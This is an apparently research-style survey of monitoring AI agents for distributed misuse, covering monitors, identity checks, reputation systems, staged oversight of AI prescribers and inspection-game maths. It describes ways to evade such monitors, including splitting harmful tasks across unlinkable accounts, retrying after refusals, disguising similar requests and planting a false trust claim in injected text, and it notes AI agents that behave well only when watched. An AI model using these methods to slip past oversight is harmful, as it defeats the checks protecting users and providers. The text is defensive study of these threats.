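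A small memory can still lose the fragments that matter. Isak and Dressman found that a compressed history became less useful when harmless sessions diluted it or when an attacker flooded it with duplicates. Their system, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user of the components that various attacks need. It ticks a component when a session produces it and never removes the tick, so harmless and repeated sessions don't change the checklist. Magnet flags a user who has produced a set fraction of the components for any one attack.

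Such a checklist, like any permanent record, eventually flags honest users too. Suppose an attack needs five components, and a web developer has a 20% chance each year of obtaining each one for ordinary work. If the chances are independent, about 0.03% of such developers complete the list within one year and 14% within five years.

Even a monitor with a complete record may raise its alarm at the wrong time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, each containing a whole task. They counted an alarm as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. With the false positive rate capped at 10%, most monitors flagged 78–96% of harmful tasks that had been split up, but those that judged the agent's actions raised their first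 alarm within that period in only 33–50% of cases.

Most of the mistimed alarms were early, which is better for the victim than late ones. But the monitors may be reacting to a dangerous topic rather than to what the agent does. When Pramod and colleagues changed the transcripts so that the agent refused at its first harmful step, monitors of this type still flagged 28–48% of them on most models. Misuse spread over several accounts is harder to detect than the misuse in these tests, because no single transcript contains the whole task.

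### Grouping suspicious requests across accounts

Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to do this automatically and fast enough to refuse requests as they arrive.

They first built an attack to test it on. In this attack, a weaker model that knows the goal gives narrow tasks, described as ordinary engineering, to stronger agents in separate accounts. On a set of hard hacking exercises, the weaker model solved none by itself and about 37% with the agents' help. A standard monitor, which judges each transcript separately, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

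The new monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the transcript into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the most similar group of earlier transcripts from all users. If none is close enough, it starts a new group.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious transcripts and removes duplicates.
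4. If the request is fairly suspicious, or the group's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the group's main evidence and decides whether to refuse.

The system compares each request with a summary of each group instead of every past transcript, and it rarely uses the language model. About 99% of requests therefore take hardly any longer than under the standard monitor. The table compares the two systems in simulated traffic. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its requests.

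| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Grouping also shortened the delay before detection. In one comparison at 100 to 1, the delay fell by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4.

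The improvement is real, but false alarms are still a problem. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, a stream with 272 harmful conversations has 27,200 harmless ones, and a 1.47% false alarm rate means refusals in about 400 of them. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than that on a real service, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The measure also overstates the protection, because an attacker who gets one refusal can try again from another account.

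Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They made over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They could split one attack among several groups and delay the review by changing file names and vocabulary, so the researchers made the monitor also check neighbouring groups. Ambiguous transcripts also stayed in groups too long and caused false alarms.

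The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People who were refused tended to try variations of the same message under new IDs, so the variations all ended up in one group. The monitor became more likely to flag an attack as related activity built up in other sessions, so attackers who kept reusing material increased their risk of being flagged.

### When nothing links the accounts

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker whose accounts can't be linked to each other. Suppose a harmful program has three parts, and three accounts each ask for a different one. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, no monitor that relies on those records can tell the cases apart. A model that understands the requests better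 wouldn't help, because the records don't show who receives the answers.

The provider can still stop the attack by refusing one necessary part to everybody. Suppose honest users make 40 requests for the first part, 25 for the second and ten for the third. Refusing the third part to everyone stops the attack at a cost of ten honest refusals. Doing so with a probability of one half stops half of all attacks and costs five refusals on average. For an attacker who tries each part once, the lowest possible success rate is:

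success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the number of honest requests the provider is willing to refuse, and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack, which is ten in this example. With several tasks, the provider has to block one part of each, and D is the total number of honest requests it refuses if it always picks the part that leads to the fewest refusals. Sun and colleagues' benchmark has 91 tasks with 365 parts in total. If there is one honest request for each part, stopping every attack means refusing 91 of 365 honest requests, or 25%. If the provider may refuse only 1% of them, the attacker still succeeds 96% of the time.

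That formula applies when honest requests look just like the attacker's, even in the accounts they come from. The central theoretical result is that the trade-off depends on how the provider can group honest requests for the same capabilities. If the same recognisable accounts keep making those requests, the provider can spot a new account and refuse its first request for a necessary part. If honest requests also come from new accounts, refusing new accounts affects honest users and the attacker equally.

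Stopping every single-attempt attack meant refusing about 0.8% of the benchmark's 11,393 honest requests when they came from stable groups, and 17.5% when each came from a new group. Sun and colleagues also tried many random groupings between these extremes, and the median attack success rate was 80% with honest refusals capped at 1%. Even the favourable case of stable groups is vulnerable to reputation farming, because the attacker's accounts would no longer look new.

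#### Trying again after a refusal

Retries also weaken the favourable case. Suppose a task has four parts and the monitor lets each request through half the time. An attacker with one attempt per part gets all four through about 6% of the time, while one with five independent attempts per part succeeds 88% of the time. In Sun and colleagues' calculations for the stable groups, the attacker's success rate was 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

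An attacker also learns more from a refusal than the provider does. The attacker finds out that one combination of wording and account failed, but the provider doesn't find out whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user. In one experiment, a fixed approach succeeded in 47.2% of cases, while a standard trial-and-error algorithm that received only the allow or block decisions succeeded in 99.4%.

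#### Ten policies under a budget

The researchers tested ten policies, including one with no defence. A policy stayed within budget if it refused at most 1% of honest requests for the same capabilities and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten either failed to stop attacks or exceeded the budget. The table shows some of the results for single attempts. The "familiar" tasks resemble those used to train and tune the defences, and the "new" ones come from task families that weren't used for either.

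| Policy | Familiar: attack success | Familiar: honest refusals | New: attack success | New: honest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Language model reads history and task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Adapted version of the grouping monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of each request's capability, all users pooled | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

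The table shows refusals of honest requests for the same capabilities. On the new tasks, every policy within budget let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them succeed within two. The last policy had perfect information, which no real monitor has, and could still stop attacks only by refusing about a quarter of these honest requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused no honest requests and stopped no attacks.

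These figures depend on how many honest people want the same things as the attacker. The worst results came with about 12 honest requests for each of the attacker's. When the ratio was one to one, two of the policies limited the attacker's success on a single attempt to 40% and 65% while staying within budget, but five attempts raised it to 84% and 100%. Capabilities that few honest users need are therefore easier to protect than common ones. Code for sending email, for example, may get thousands of honest requests for each harmful one.

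The researchers created the tasks and honest requests themselves because public data do not show who combines answers from different accounts. A provider therefore can't learn from the experiments how many of its own users resemble the hard case.

### Why the two results differ

The grouping monitor caught at least two thirds of distributed attacks, but an adapted version of it caught none in the later study. The results are compatible because the studies used different assumptions about the links between accounts and different measures of success and harm.

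| | Grouping monitor study | Unlinkable identities study |
|---|---|---|
| What links the attacker's accounts | Similar content, often about the same target | Nothing that separates them from honest users |
| Harmless traffic | Ordinary coding and web sessions | Also includes requests for the same capabilities |
| Harmless traffic refused | 1.5–4.3% of conversations | At most 1% of same-capability requests and 0.5% of others |
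| When the defence succeeds | It refuses at least one request | The attacker never gets every part |

The first row matters most. In the grouping study, several agents often examined the same file, so their transcripts were similar. Attackers of the monitor succeeded most when they disguised this similarity, which is a step towards the situation Sun and colleagues describe. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works very hard at disguise can still hide evidence.

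The adapted monitor's complete failure is weak evidence against the original. The adaptation received only requests, while the original read the agents' transcripts. The adaptation also refused nothing at the threshold Sun and colleagues chose for it. The theorem is a stronger objection because it applies to every monitor that works from the same records. It does not apply to a provider with independent evidence, such as a trusted log of what the agents did or reliable proof that two accounts share an owner.

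A provider can also make new accounts more expensive. In the earlier four-part task, if each request passes half the time, the attacker needs eight attempts on average. If each attempt needs a new $20 account, the total is $160. Refusing nine requests in ten would raise the total to $800, but would also turn away nine honest newcomers in ten. Raising the account price to $100 would also bring the attacker's total to $800 without any extra refusals, although some honest people would decide that the service isn't worth $100.

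The researchers behind the 2025 benchmark suggest stronger identity or payment checks for this reason. Such checks can also control access to particular capabilities. They work only if the attacker can't buy or steal accounts that have already passed them, and they require honest users to give up some privacy.

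## AI systems that are checked less as they earn trust

Checking all of an AI system's work can cost more than the system saves, so regulators and users tend to check less as it builds up a good record. A medical AI pilot program in Utah is a useful example because its rules for reducing checks are public.

### Acne prescriptions in three stages

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the company Nolla Health could let an AI write new acne prescriptions. Patients verify their identity, answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The AI can choose only from a fixed set of treatments applied to the skin. It must refuse or hand off certain cases, including patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. Utah calls these rules "hard stops".

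Nobody has reported an attack on the pilot. The table shows how oversight loosens, according to the company's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
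| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same sequence. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different timetable, with daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3.

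To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time, cause no serious adverse events and miss no hard stops. The state must also approve in writing. If the pilot began on 5 October, as its announced end date implies, stage 3 can't start before 28 December 2026.

### What a good record can show

Stage 1 is good at finding common mistakes. If each of the 100 patients gets one prescription and physicians would agree with the AI 90% of the time in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. At exactly 96%, the chance of passing would be about 79%, so a system that meets the standard could still fail through bad luck.

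Rare mistakes are much harder to find. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of no such case among the first 100 patients, and a 61% chance of none among the first 500. A clean record at the end of stage 2 would therefore be weak evidence against harms that rare. Stage 2 also reveals mistakes only after patients have received the prescriptions, although the harm from a wrong acne cream is usually limited.

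A physician can also agree with the AI when it is wrong. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion may accept a choice they would not have made alone. And if the physician and the AI both rely on the patient's scan and answers, they can make the same mistake.

This matters if patients learn which answers work. A patient refused a prescription after reporting a pregnancy may guess why and answer differently next time. The identity check makes it harder to try again under another name, but it can't stop patients from sharing those answers. A reviewing physician would see only the false answer and might well approve the prescription. Coached patients could raise the agreement rate, because their cases would look simpler than they are.

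Such patients could try to evade the AI's rules at any stage, though relaxed oversight would help them. A physician who reads every case might notice twenty questionnaires with suspiciously similar answers, but a 10% sample would include about two of them.

People have little motive to deceive in this pilot, since few would go to much trouble for acne cream. That makes acne a sensible place to start, but a year without deception over acne cream would be poor evidence about a drug that people want to misuse or resell.

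Updating the model poses a separate risk because the system's record comes from the version that physicians checked. A new version could make new mistakes while being checked as little as the old one, much like a browser extension that updates after a store has approved it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) offers some protection because all parties must sign any change to the company's proposal. A new model would need approval if the proposal specifies the old one or describes it closely enough. The agreement also calls for software integrity checks, which can reveal tampering but can't show whether a legitimate update prescribes worse than its predecessor.

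The company has some influence over the evidence too. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The state therefore has good reason to check the reviews independently, though his dual role doesn't mean they are biased. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it verifies the key figures in company reports, and that outside auditors examine decision logs and stress-test the safeguards.

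### How the state can tighten oversight again

The company must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The AI then immediately loses its autonomy, and physicians go back to checking every prescription. The state can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

This response is strict, but it depends on somebody noticing a dramatic failure, and a gradual decline in the quality of prescriptions might not cause one. The company's monthly and quarterly reports include agreement rates, so the state could notice a decline and step in. But the published triggers for an automatic return to full review don't include a fall in agreement. Adding one would make that return less dependent on a patient being hurt first.

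Utah has already tightened one rule in an older pilot, run by the company Doctronic. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Originally, Doctronic could ask to move the pilot out of its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250, and the state still has to approve the move.

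Under the old rule, 240 renewals of blood pressure tablets and ten of antidepressants could have loosened the checks on both. Marketplaces have the same problem when a hundred small sales qualify a seller to make a large one. The new rule counts each group of drugs separately, so a good record on an easy, common task no longer loosens the checks on a harder one. But checks take longer to loosen, and a rarely used group of drugs may never reach 250 renewals.

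In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for phase one, but it will not apply once physicians no longer approve every renewal.

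While Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one, the Utah Department of Commerce reported on a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities in the system under adversarial use. Ordinary patients may never try what those testers tried, so hundreds of uneventful renewals would not show that the weaknesses were gone.

### Fewer refusals for approved security experts

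AI companies also relax safeguards for approved users. Security experts who study malware often send requests that look like a criminal's, so a cautious model refuses both. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber to reduce these refusals. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and an invitation-only tier offered more permissive models. Approved users were still not allowed to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems without permission.

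Anthropic opened a similar Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, alongside its model Claude Opus 4.7. It was meant for professionals whose work includes searching for software flaws and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

An identity check resists conditioning better than a behaviour score because an attacker can't pass it by sending harmless requests for a month. A banned user also can't easily return under a new name. If a provider also trusted accounts more for a clean history, attackers could farm reputation again. But a provider that ignored history entirely could miss signs that an approved user had started to misuse their access.

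Identity checks are weaker against thieves who take over approved accounts, as in the bank simulations. Approving a whole team increases this risk because the attacker can target its most careless member. If each employee has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, a team of 50 has about a 39% chance per year of losing control of at least one.

The remaining prohibitions are also hard to enforce because the same test can be legal on one server and a crime on another, depending on whether the owner gave permission. The model usually can't check this, and the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign took advantage by falsely claiming to be authorised. Verification lets the provider hold somebody responsible for such a claim, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

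### Users who stop approving each step

People who work with AI agents also relax as they gain experience. A coding agent can ask permission before it edits a file or runs a command, or the user can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of its own agent, Claude Code, let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

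This looks like an adaptive defence that weakens after a period of calm. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step in advance and so have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that experienced users are equally safe. A user may interrupt to correct a poor design choice rather than a security problem. The comparison can also reflect differences between people as well as changes in habits, because those who distrust agents may stop using them long before their 750th session. Measuring the effect on safety would require something like planting the same harmful action in the work of new and experienced users and counting how many in each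 group stopped it in time.

Some actions need to be checked beforehand because the user can't undo them. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong part of a program, the user can interrupt and restore the old version, but if it sends a password to a stranger, the harm is done before the user can react. A user could therefore let the agent edit files freely but still require approval before it sends data outside the company or deletes anything permanently.

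An attacker may also benefit from trust that the agent earned, without having to behave well first. Hundreds of sessions of honest work show that the agent usually does what the user wants, but they provide little evidence about the safety of a tool installed this morning or a web page the agent is reading for the first time. If the user has stopped approving individual actions, the new tool or page faces the same relaxed checks.

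### Reputations for tools and other agents

One way to address this is to give each tool and agent its own record. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where AI agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Ratings run from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless. Cairn combines them into a score and a measure of confidence, which rises as recent evidence accumulates. Something with no ratings scores 0.5 with zero confidence, so users can tell an unknown tool from one with a mixed record.

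In Cairn, each rating loses half its weight every three days. By the formula in the paper, an agent that receives 20 perfect ratings at once sees its score rise to about 0.90. If nobody rates it for the next 12 days, the score drops back to about 0.56, and its confidence falls just below the level that Cairn requires before recommending anything. An attacker therefore can't build a good reputation and save it for months, as ShadyPanda could with its browser extensions.

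Bad records fade just as fast. After 20 ratings of zero, the score is about 0.10, but 12 days without new ratings bring it back to about 0.44. The attacker can therefore raise the score by waiting, without having to behave well.

In simulations by Chard and colleagues, some agents answered correctly at first and then always gave wrong answers. The system detected 95% of them within the simulated period, and the rest when the simulation ran longer. Other agents then mostly avoided them, so few new ratings arrived and the old ones faded. The bad agents came back into use and were caught again, each time after their wrong answers had harmed whoever called them.

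A strict filter did not solve this. When agents used only peers with a good enough score and enough confidence, the system identified liars very poorly, with an F1 score of 0.07, compared with 0.94 when agents chose peers in proportion to their scores and 1.00 when they chose at random. The filter cut off the interactions that would have produced evidence. An operator could instead send suspect agents harmless test tasks, which would keep the evidence current without exposing real users. The tests would have to look like real tasks, or an attacker could answer them correctly and cheat only on the real ones.

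False ratings are another weakness. The system kept working while dishonest raters were a minority, but it failed abruptly as their share approached half. If new agents are easy to create, an attacker may need only a few accounts to reach that share of a little-used tool's raters.

### An agent that widens what it trusts

An agent also has to decide which parts of a web page or email to believe. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The agent can't protect itself by ignoring everything it reads, because some tasks depend on that material. If a user asks it to book a table using login details stored in a file, it needs the file and the instructions on the restaurant's website.

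*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) lets the agent's trust grow during the task. At first, it trusts only the user's request. Whenever the agent reads something, a small AI model splits the text into pieces and marks each one as relevant or irrelevant to the task. ATrust adds the relevant pieces to its trusted information, which helps the model judge the next text. Because the model judges each piece separately, one useful sentence on a website doesn't lead ATrust to trust the whole site.

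The researchers tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 60 long tasks with 560 attempted injections. The results below are from tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the agent.

| Defence | Attack | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 50.19% | 37.02% |
| ATrust, trusting only the user's request | Ordinary | 14.04% | 42.58% |
| ATrust, with growing trust | Ordinary | 3.61% | 46.20% |
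| ATrust, with growing trust | Automatically refined | 8.26% | 38.94% |
| ATrust, with growing trust | False claim of trustworthiness | 12.11% | 38.35% |

Widening trust made the agent safer against ordinary attacks. This seems to contradict much of the evidence on adaptive defences, but this system relaxes because it has learned more about the task, not because a period of calm has passed. The extra context helps it recognise instructions that don't belong. A much stricter defence, CaMeL, stopped every attack in the same setting but completed none of the users' tasks.

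The false claim was a single sentence, placed before the hidden instructions, that told the agent its sources were trustworthy and useful. It more than tripled the attacks' success rate, although three quarters of the attacks that would have worked on an undefended agent still failed. The model that marks the pieces has to read the attacker's text, so the text can influence its judgement. Special training helped considerably. When Zhang and Lu used general-purpose models instead, 24–35% of ordinary attacks succeeded.

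It is unclear how much the false claim exploited the growing trust. The claim arrived with the harmful instructions, so it may have fooled the model on the spot, which would be evasion. Separating the two effects would require testing the same claim on the version that trusts only the user's request.

A slower attack would test the growth of trust more directly. A web page could first supply an accurate detail that the task needs, so that a later instruction seems relevant because it fits that detail. ATrust adds to its trusted information during a task and has no step for removing information that later looks suspicious. But it starts each new task with only the user's request, so an attacker would have to complete both steps within one task.

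## Which design choices resist trust-building, and what they cost

Unlike ATrust, which starts over with each task, most of the other defences let an attacker keep a gain for weeks or years. The eight cases compare as follows.

| Case | What relaxed | Who supplied the evidence | Time needed | Attacker's gain | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and plant monitors | A baseline relearned from recent readings | The attacker, alongside honest traffic or sensors | Three weeks on Abilene; 1–39 faked samples in a water plant | Missed floods rose from under 4% to 50%; hidden sensor attacks | Medians, linked sensors, a second detector |
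| Centroid detector | The centre of the normal range | The attacker and honest visitors | A few thousand requests | An exploit accepted as normal | The honest share of the data, a false-alarm brake |
| Bank transfers | One customer's history and the retrained model | The thief's accepted transfers | Up to two months | €1,400–12,900 per customer for a thief with limited knowledge | Catching the first fraud |
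| Credit and marketplace accounts | A credit limit or trust score | The account's owner and accomplices | Months to years | About $28,600 per invented person in New Jersey | Credit limits, held payments, the identity cost |
| Software | Trust in a publisher's updates | The publisher | 28 months for XZ Utils, about five years for the oldest extensions | A backdoor in 300,000 browsers | Slow adoption and luck for XZ, very little for the extensions |
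| AI conversations | The conversation's suspicion score | The user | Minutes | Help that the model should refuse | Keeping the highest score, rereading everything |
| AI accounts | Nothing, since each new account has a blank record | Nobody | The time to open accounts | 43–68% of split tasks completed | Similarities between requests, the price of accounts |
| AI under staged oversight | The share of work that people check | The AI's record, partly reported by its company | At least 12 weeks in Utah | No known attack | A narrow list of treatments, a lasting 10% sample |

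The main difference is that a poisoned baseline relaxes the defence towards everybody, while a good repayment record changes only how lenders treat one borrower. Once the Abilene detector had learned to accept uneven traffic along one flow, it would have missed a flood there from anyone.

Attacks that shift a shared baseline need different remedies from attacks that build up a good individual record. Honest users' data pull a shared baseline back towards normal, so the operator needs to limit how much any one source contributes. No honest data correct an individual record when the attacker supplies all of it, so the operator has to limit what a good record allows or make one harder to build.

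Some cases need both. The bank thieves made a tiny share of all transfers, but their transfers could make up most of one customer's history. A software publisher's reputation is tied to one identity, but anyone who abuses it reaches every user at once.

### Longer memory and a fixed reference

A longer memory forces an attacker to behave well for longer or to send more data. Extending TrustGuard's memory by half, for example, roughly tripled the amount of good behaviour an attack required. But the system is also slower to accept real changes in honest users' behaviour, and their old mistakes count against them for longer.

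A second, fixed baseline deals with drift more directly. If the office monitor in the first example also raised an alarm whenever daily traffic passed twice its original level, it would catch the attacker on day 27. But an office with no attacker whose traffic grew by a quarter every year would set off the same alarm after a little over three years, and somebody would have to decide whether the growth was genuine.

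That decision is safer if it rests on data that the attacker can't influence. The best evidence comes from ConfGuard, the monitor for engine maintenance, which resisted a persistent attacker better when it updated its reference only at inspections, unless the inspections were so far apart that the reference went stale. A fixed reference therefore needs regular renewal, and each renewal requires an inspection.

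### Slow recovery after bad conduct

A system can also make trust slower to regain than to lose. Under TrustGuard's harsher weighting of past behavior, an attacker could cheat only once every 12 intervals instead of every five. Srivatsa and colleagues wanted recovery to be harder for members who had behaved worse, but still possible for anyone who behaved well for long enough. However, an honest seller who had one bad week would wait as long to regain trust as a cheat would.

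The rule works best when accounts are hard to replace and honest lapses are rare. It is a poor fit for conversations with AI models, because an attacker refused for the rest of a conversation can open a new one for free, while an honest user may lose an hour of work. Forgiving quickly is also risky. In the Cairn ratings, harmful agents regained much of their score after 12 days without doing anything to earn it.

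### A minimum level of checking

An operator who checks less after good behaviour can keep some checks that good behaviour never reduces. Suppose a person checks a random fraction q of all actions, and a check reveals an abuse with probability d. Each abuse then has a chance qd of detection, and the chance of catching at least one of k abuses is:

P = 1 − (1 − qd)^k

At q = 5% and d = 0.8, each abuse has a 4% chance of detection. The chance of detecting at least one of twenty abuses is 56%, and an attacker who continues until caught commits 24 undetected abuses on average. A 10% sample, like the one planned for the last stage of Utah's acne pilot, would raise the 56% to 81%.

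*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the formula to an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year (q = 0.4) and spots 80% of the faults in them (d = 0.8). The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one year and a 69% chance over three. Raising q or d by the same proportion has the same effect. The text recommends improving d with automated checks, or aiming inspections at the likeliest faults, because both are cheaper than hiring more auditors.

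The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching abuse. If 80% of abuse methods are obvious to a reviewer and the other 20% are invisible, d is still 0.8 on average, but no number of checks will catch an attacker who uses an invisible method. Attackers can search for these methods. For example, a patient could learn which false answers an AI prescriber accepts. Reviewers therefore need some evidence that the attacker can't control, such as a pharmacy record.

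The work that human checking requires depends on the number of events. Checking 5% of a million events a day by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 4,000 hours of work a day. Checking only 100 events a day would take about eight hours, but an attacker could then commit more than 8,600 abuses before the chance of detection reached one half. A minimum level of human checking therefore suits prescriptions and large payments better than network traffic, where most checks have to be automatic.

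### When checks deter

An attacker who knows the odds of being caught may decide not to try. Inspection games are mathematical models of this decision. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes them from quality control, where nobody tries to hide the faults.

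Let g be the attacker's gain from an abuse that nobody detects, and L the net loss if somebody does, both compared with behaving honestly. The abuse brings in (1 − qd)g − qdL on average. It doesn't pay if:

qd ≥ g / (g + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state that might break an arms treaty. For public transport, the condition is to inspect a fraction of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, which is 5% for a €3 fare and a €60 fine. Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule, yet its inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that this was partly because the inspections weren't truly random, since regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

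Cheap identities weaken deterrence by reducing L, the attacker's loss when caught. If an abuse brings in $100 and detection costs the attacker an account worth $1,900, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the account is worth only $20, the chance has to be 83%. When a check catches abuse 80% of the time (d = 0.8), even checking everything would not reach that level.

A valuable account doesn't deter a large final theft either. The established marketplace seller in the earlier example would lose $3,000 by losing the account. A 4% chance of being caught deters that seller from thefts of up to $125, but deterring a $4,000 theft takes a 57% chance. These figures assume the marketplace can stop the payment when it catches the seller. If it can't, a seller caught stealing $4,000 still comes out $1,000 ahead, so no amount of checking would deter the theft. Checks should therefore become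 more frequent as the stakes rise, and happen before the marketplace releases the money.

Getting caught also ends an attacker's later chances to cheat, as *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) points out in a model of firms and inspectors. This can discourage small abuses, but it gives a patient attacker a reason to save the account for a large one.

#### Why larger penalties are a poor substitute

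Raising L reduces the need for checks but makes false accusations more harmful. In the $100 example, a loss of $19,900 would cut the necessary detection chance from 5% to 0.5%, but a wrongly accused user would lose about ten times as much. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that a firm that bears none of the harm from false accusations will drift towards very rare checks and very large penalties.

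Larger penalties may not reduce cheating if inspectors can choose how often to check. If a higher fine makes people more honest, inspectors find less cheating and check less often, until cheating is worthwhile again. In the standard model described in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), the inspection rate settles at the gain from cheating divided by the punishment, so doubling the punishment halves the rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" when one AI system audits another's work. The result assumes that both sides calculate perfectly, which real people don't.

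A promised minimum level of inspection breaks this cycle because inspectors keep checking even when they find nothing. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces a strategy can bring about lawful behaviour even with some false alarms, while some cheating remains in the same game without the announcement. The promise has to be kept through a long calm, when managers are most likely to cut the budget.

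### Random and scheduled checks

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz studied a regulator who pays to inspect a firm that cares about its reputation. If the main aim is to keep the firm working hard, inspections should be random, with the same chance at every moment. Scheduled inspections encourage the firm to work hard beforehand and slack off afterwards. Scheduled reviews are better when the regulator mainly needs information, as with aircraft safety.

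When both aims matter, the best policy in the model pauses inspections for a while after each one, then returns to random checks. This pause is less risky with the model's firm than it would be with a thief, because the firm's quality changes gradually and the effects of neglect can last until the next inspection. A thief could use the pause to empty an account in an afternoon.

A field experiment in Chile supports unpredictable checks. The country bans sales of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September. For *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with the government to vary how predictable inspections of street markets were, and sent undercover shoppers to try to buy the fish. Unpredictable visits reduced its availability by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had no inspections. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points,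 which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Weekly visits cut availability by 16 points, but twice-weekly visits cut it by only 7, again indistinguishable from zero. Vendors had started hiding hake in coolers, which was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under the other schedules. Others claimed that their fish had been on ice since August. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) explains this with a model in which vendors learn from each visit when inspectors come and what they overlook.

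Attackers similarly learn from an AI monitor whenever it refuses a request, which is how a trial-and-error algorithm beat the defence in an experiment by Sun and colleagues. An operator can reveal less by checking some requests without the user noticing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* proposes hidden random reviews of outputs that the auditor has not flagged, so that the operator can see what the auditor misses, which staff could not learn by reading only its alarms.

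Random checks can supplement other kinds. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding them to audits triggered by suspicious events, because AI agents could otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests combining regular reviews of AI developers with reviews after major changes and unannounced spot checks, which nuclear, drug and food inspectors already use. The operator can publish the rate of random checks, since deterrence depends on the rate people expect, but should keep the selection secret.

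### Limits on what one identity can take

Reputation farming loses money if each identity costs more than an attacker can take with it. The invented borrower in the earlier example cost about $2,430 to create and maintain for two years, while the average loss was $15,000. If lenders had limited that borrower to $2,400 in total, the fraudster would have lost money even if every attempt succeeded. But the same limit would apply to an honest borrower with two years of perfect repayment.

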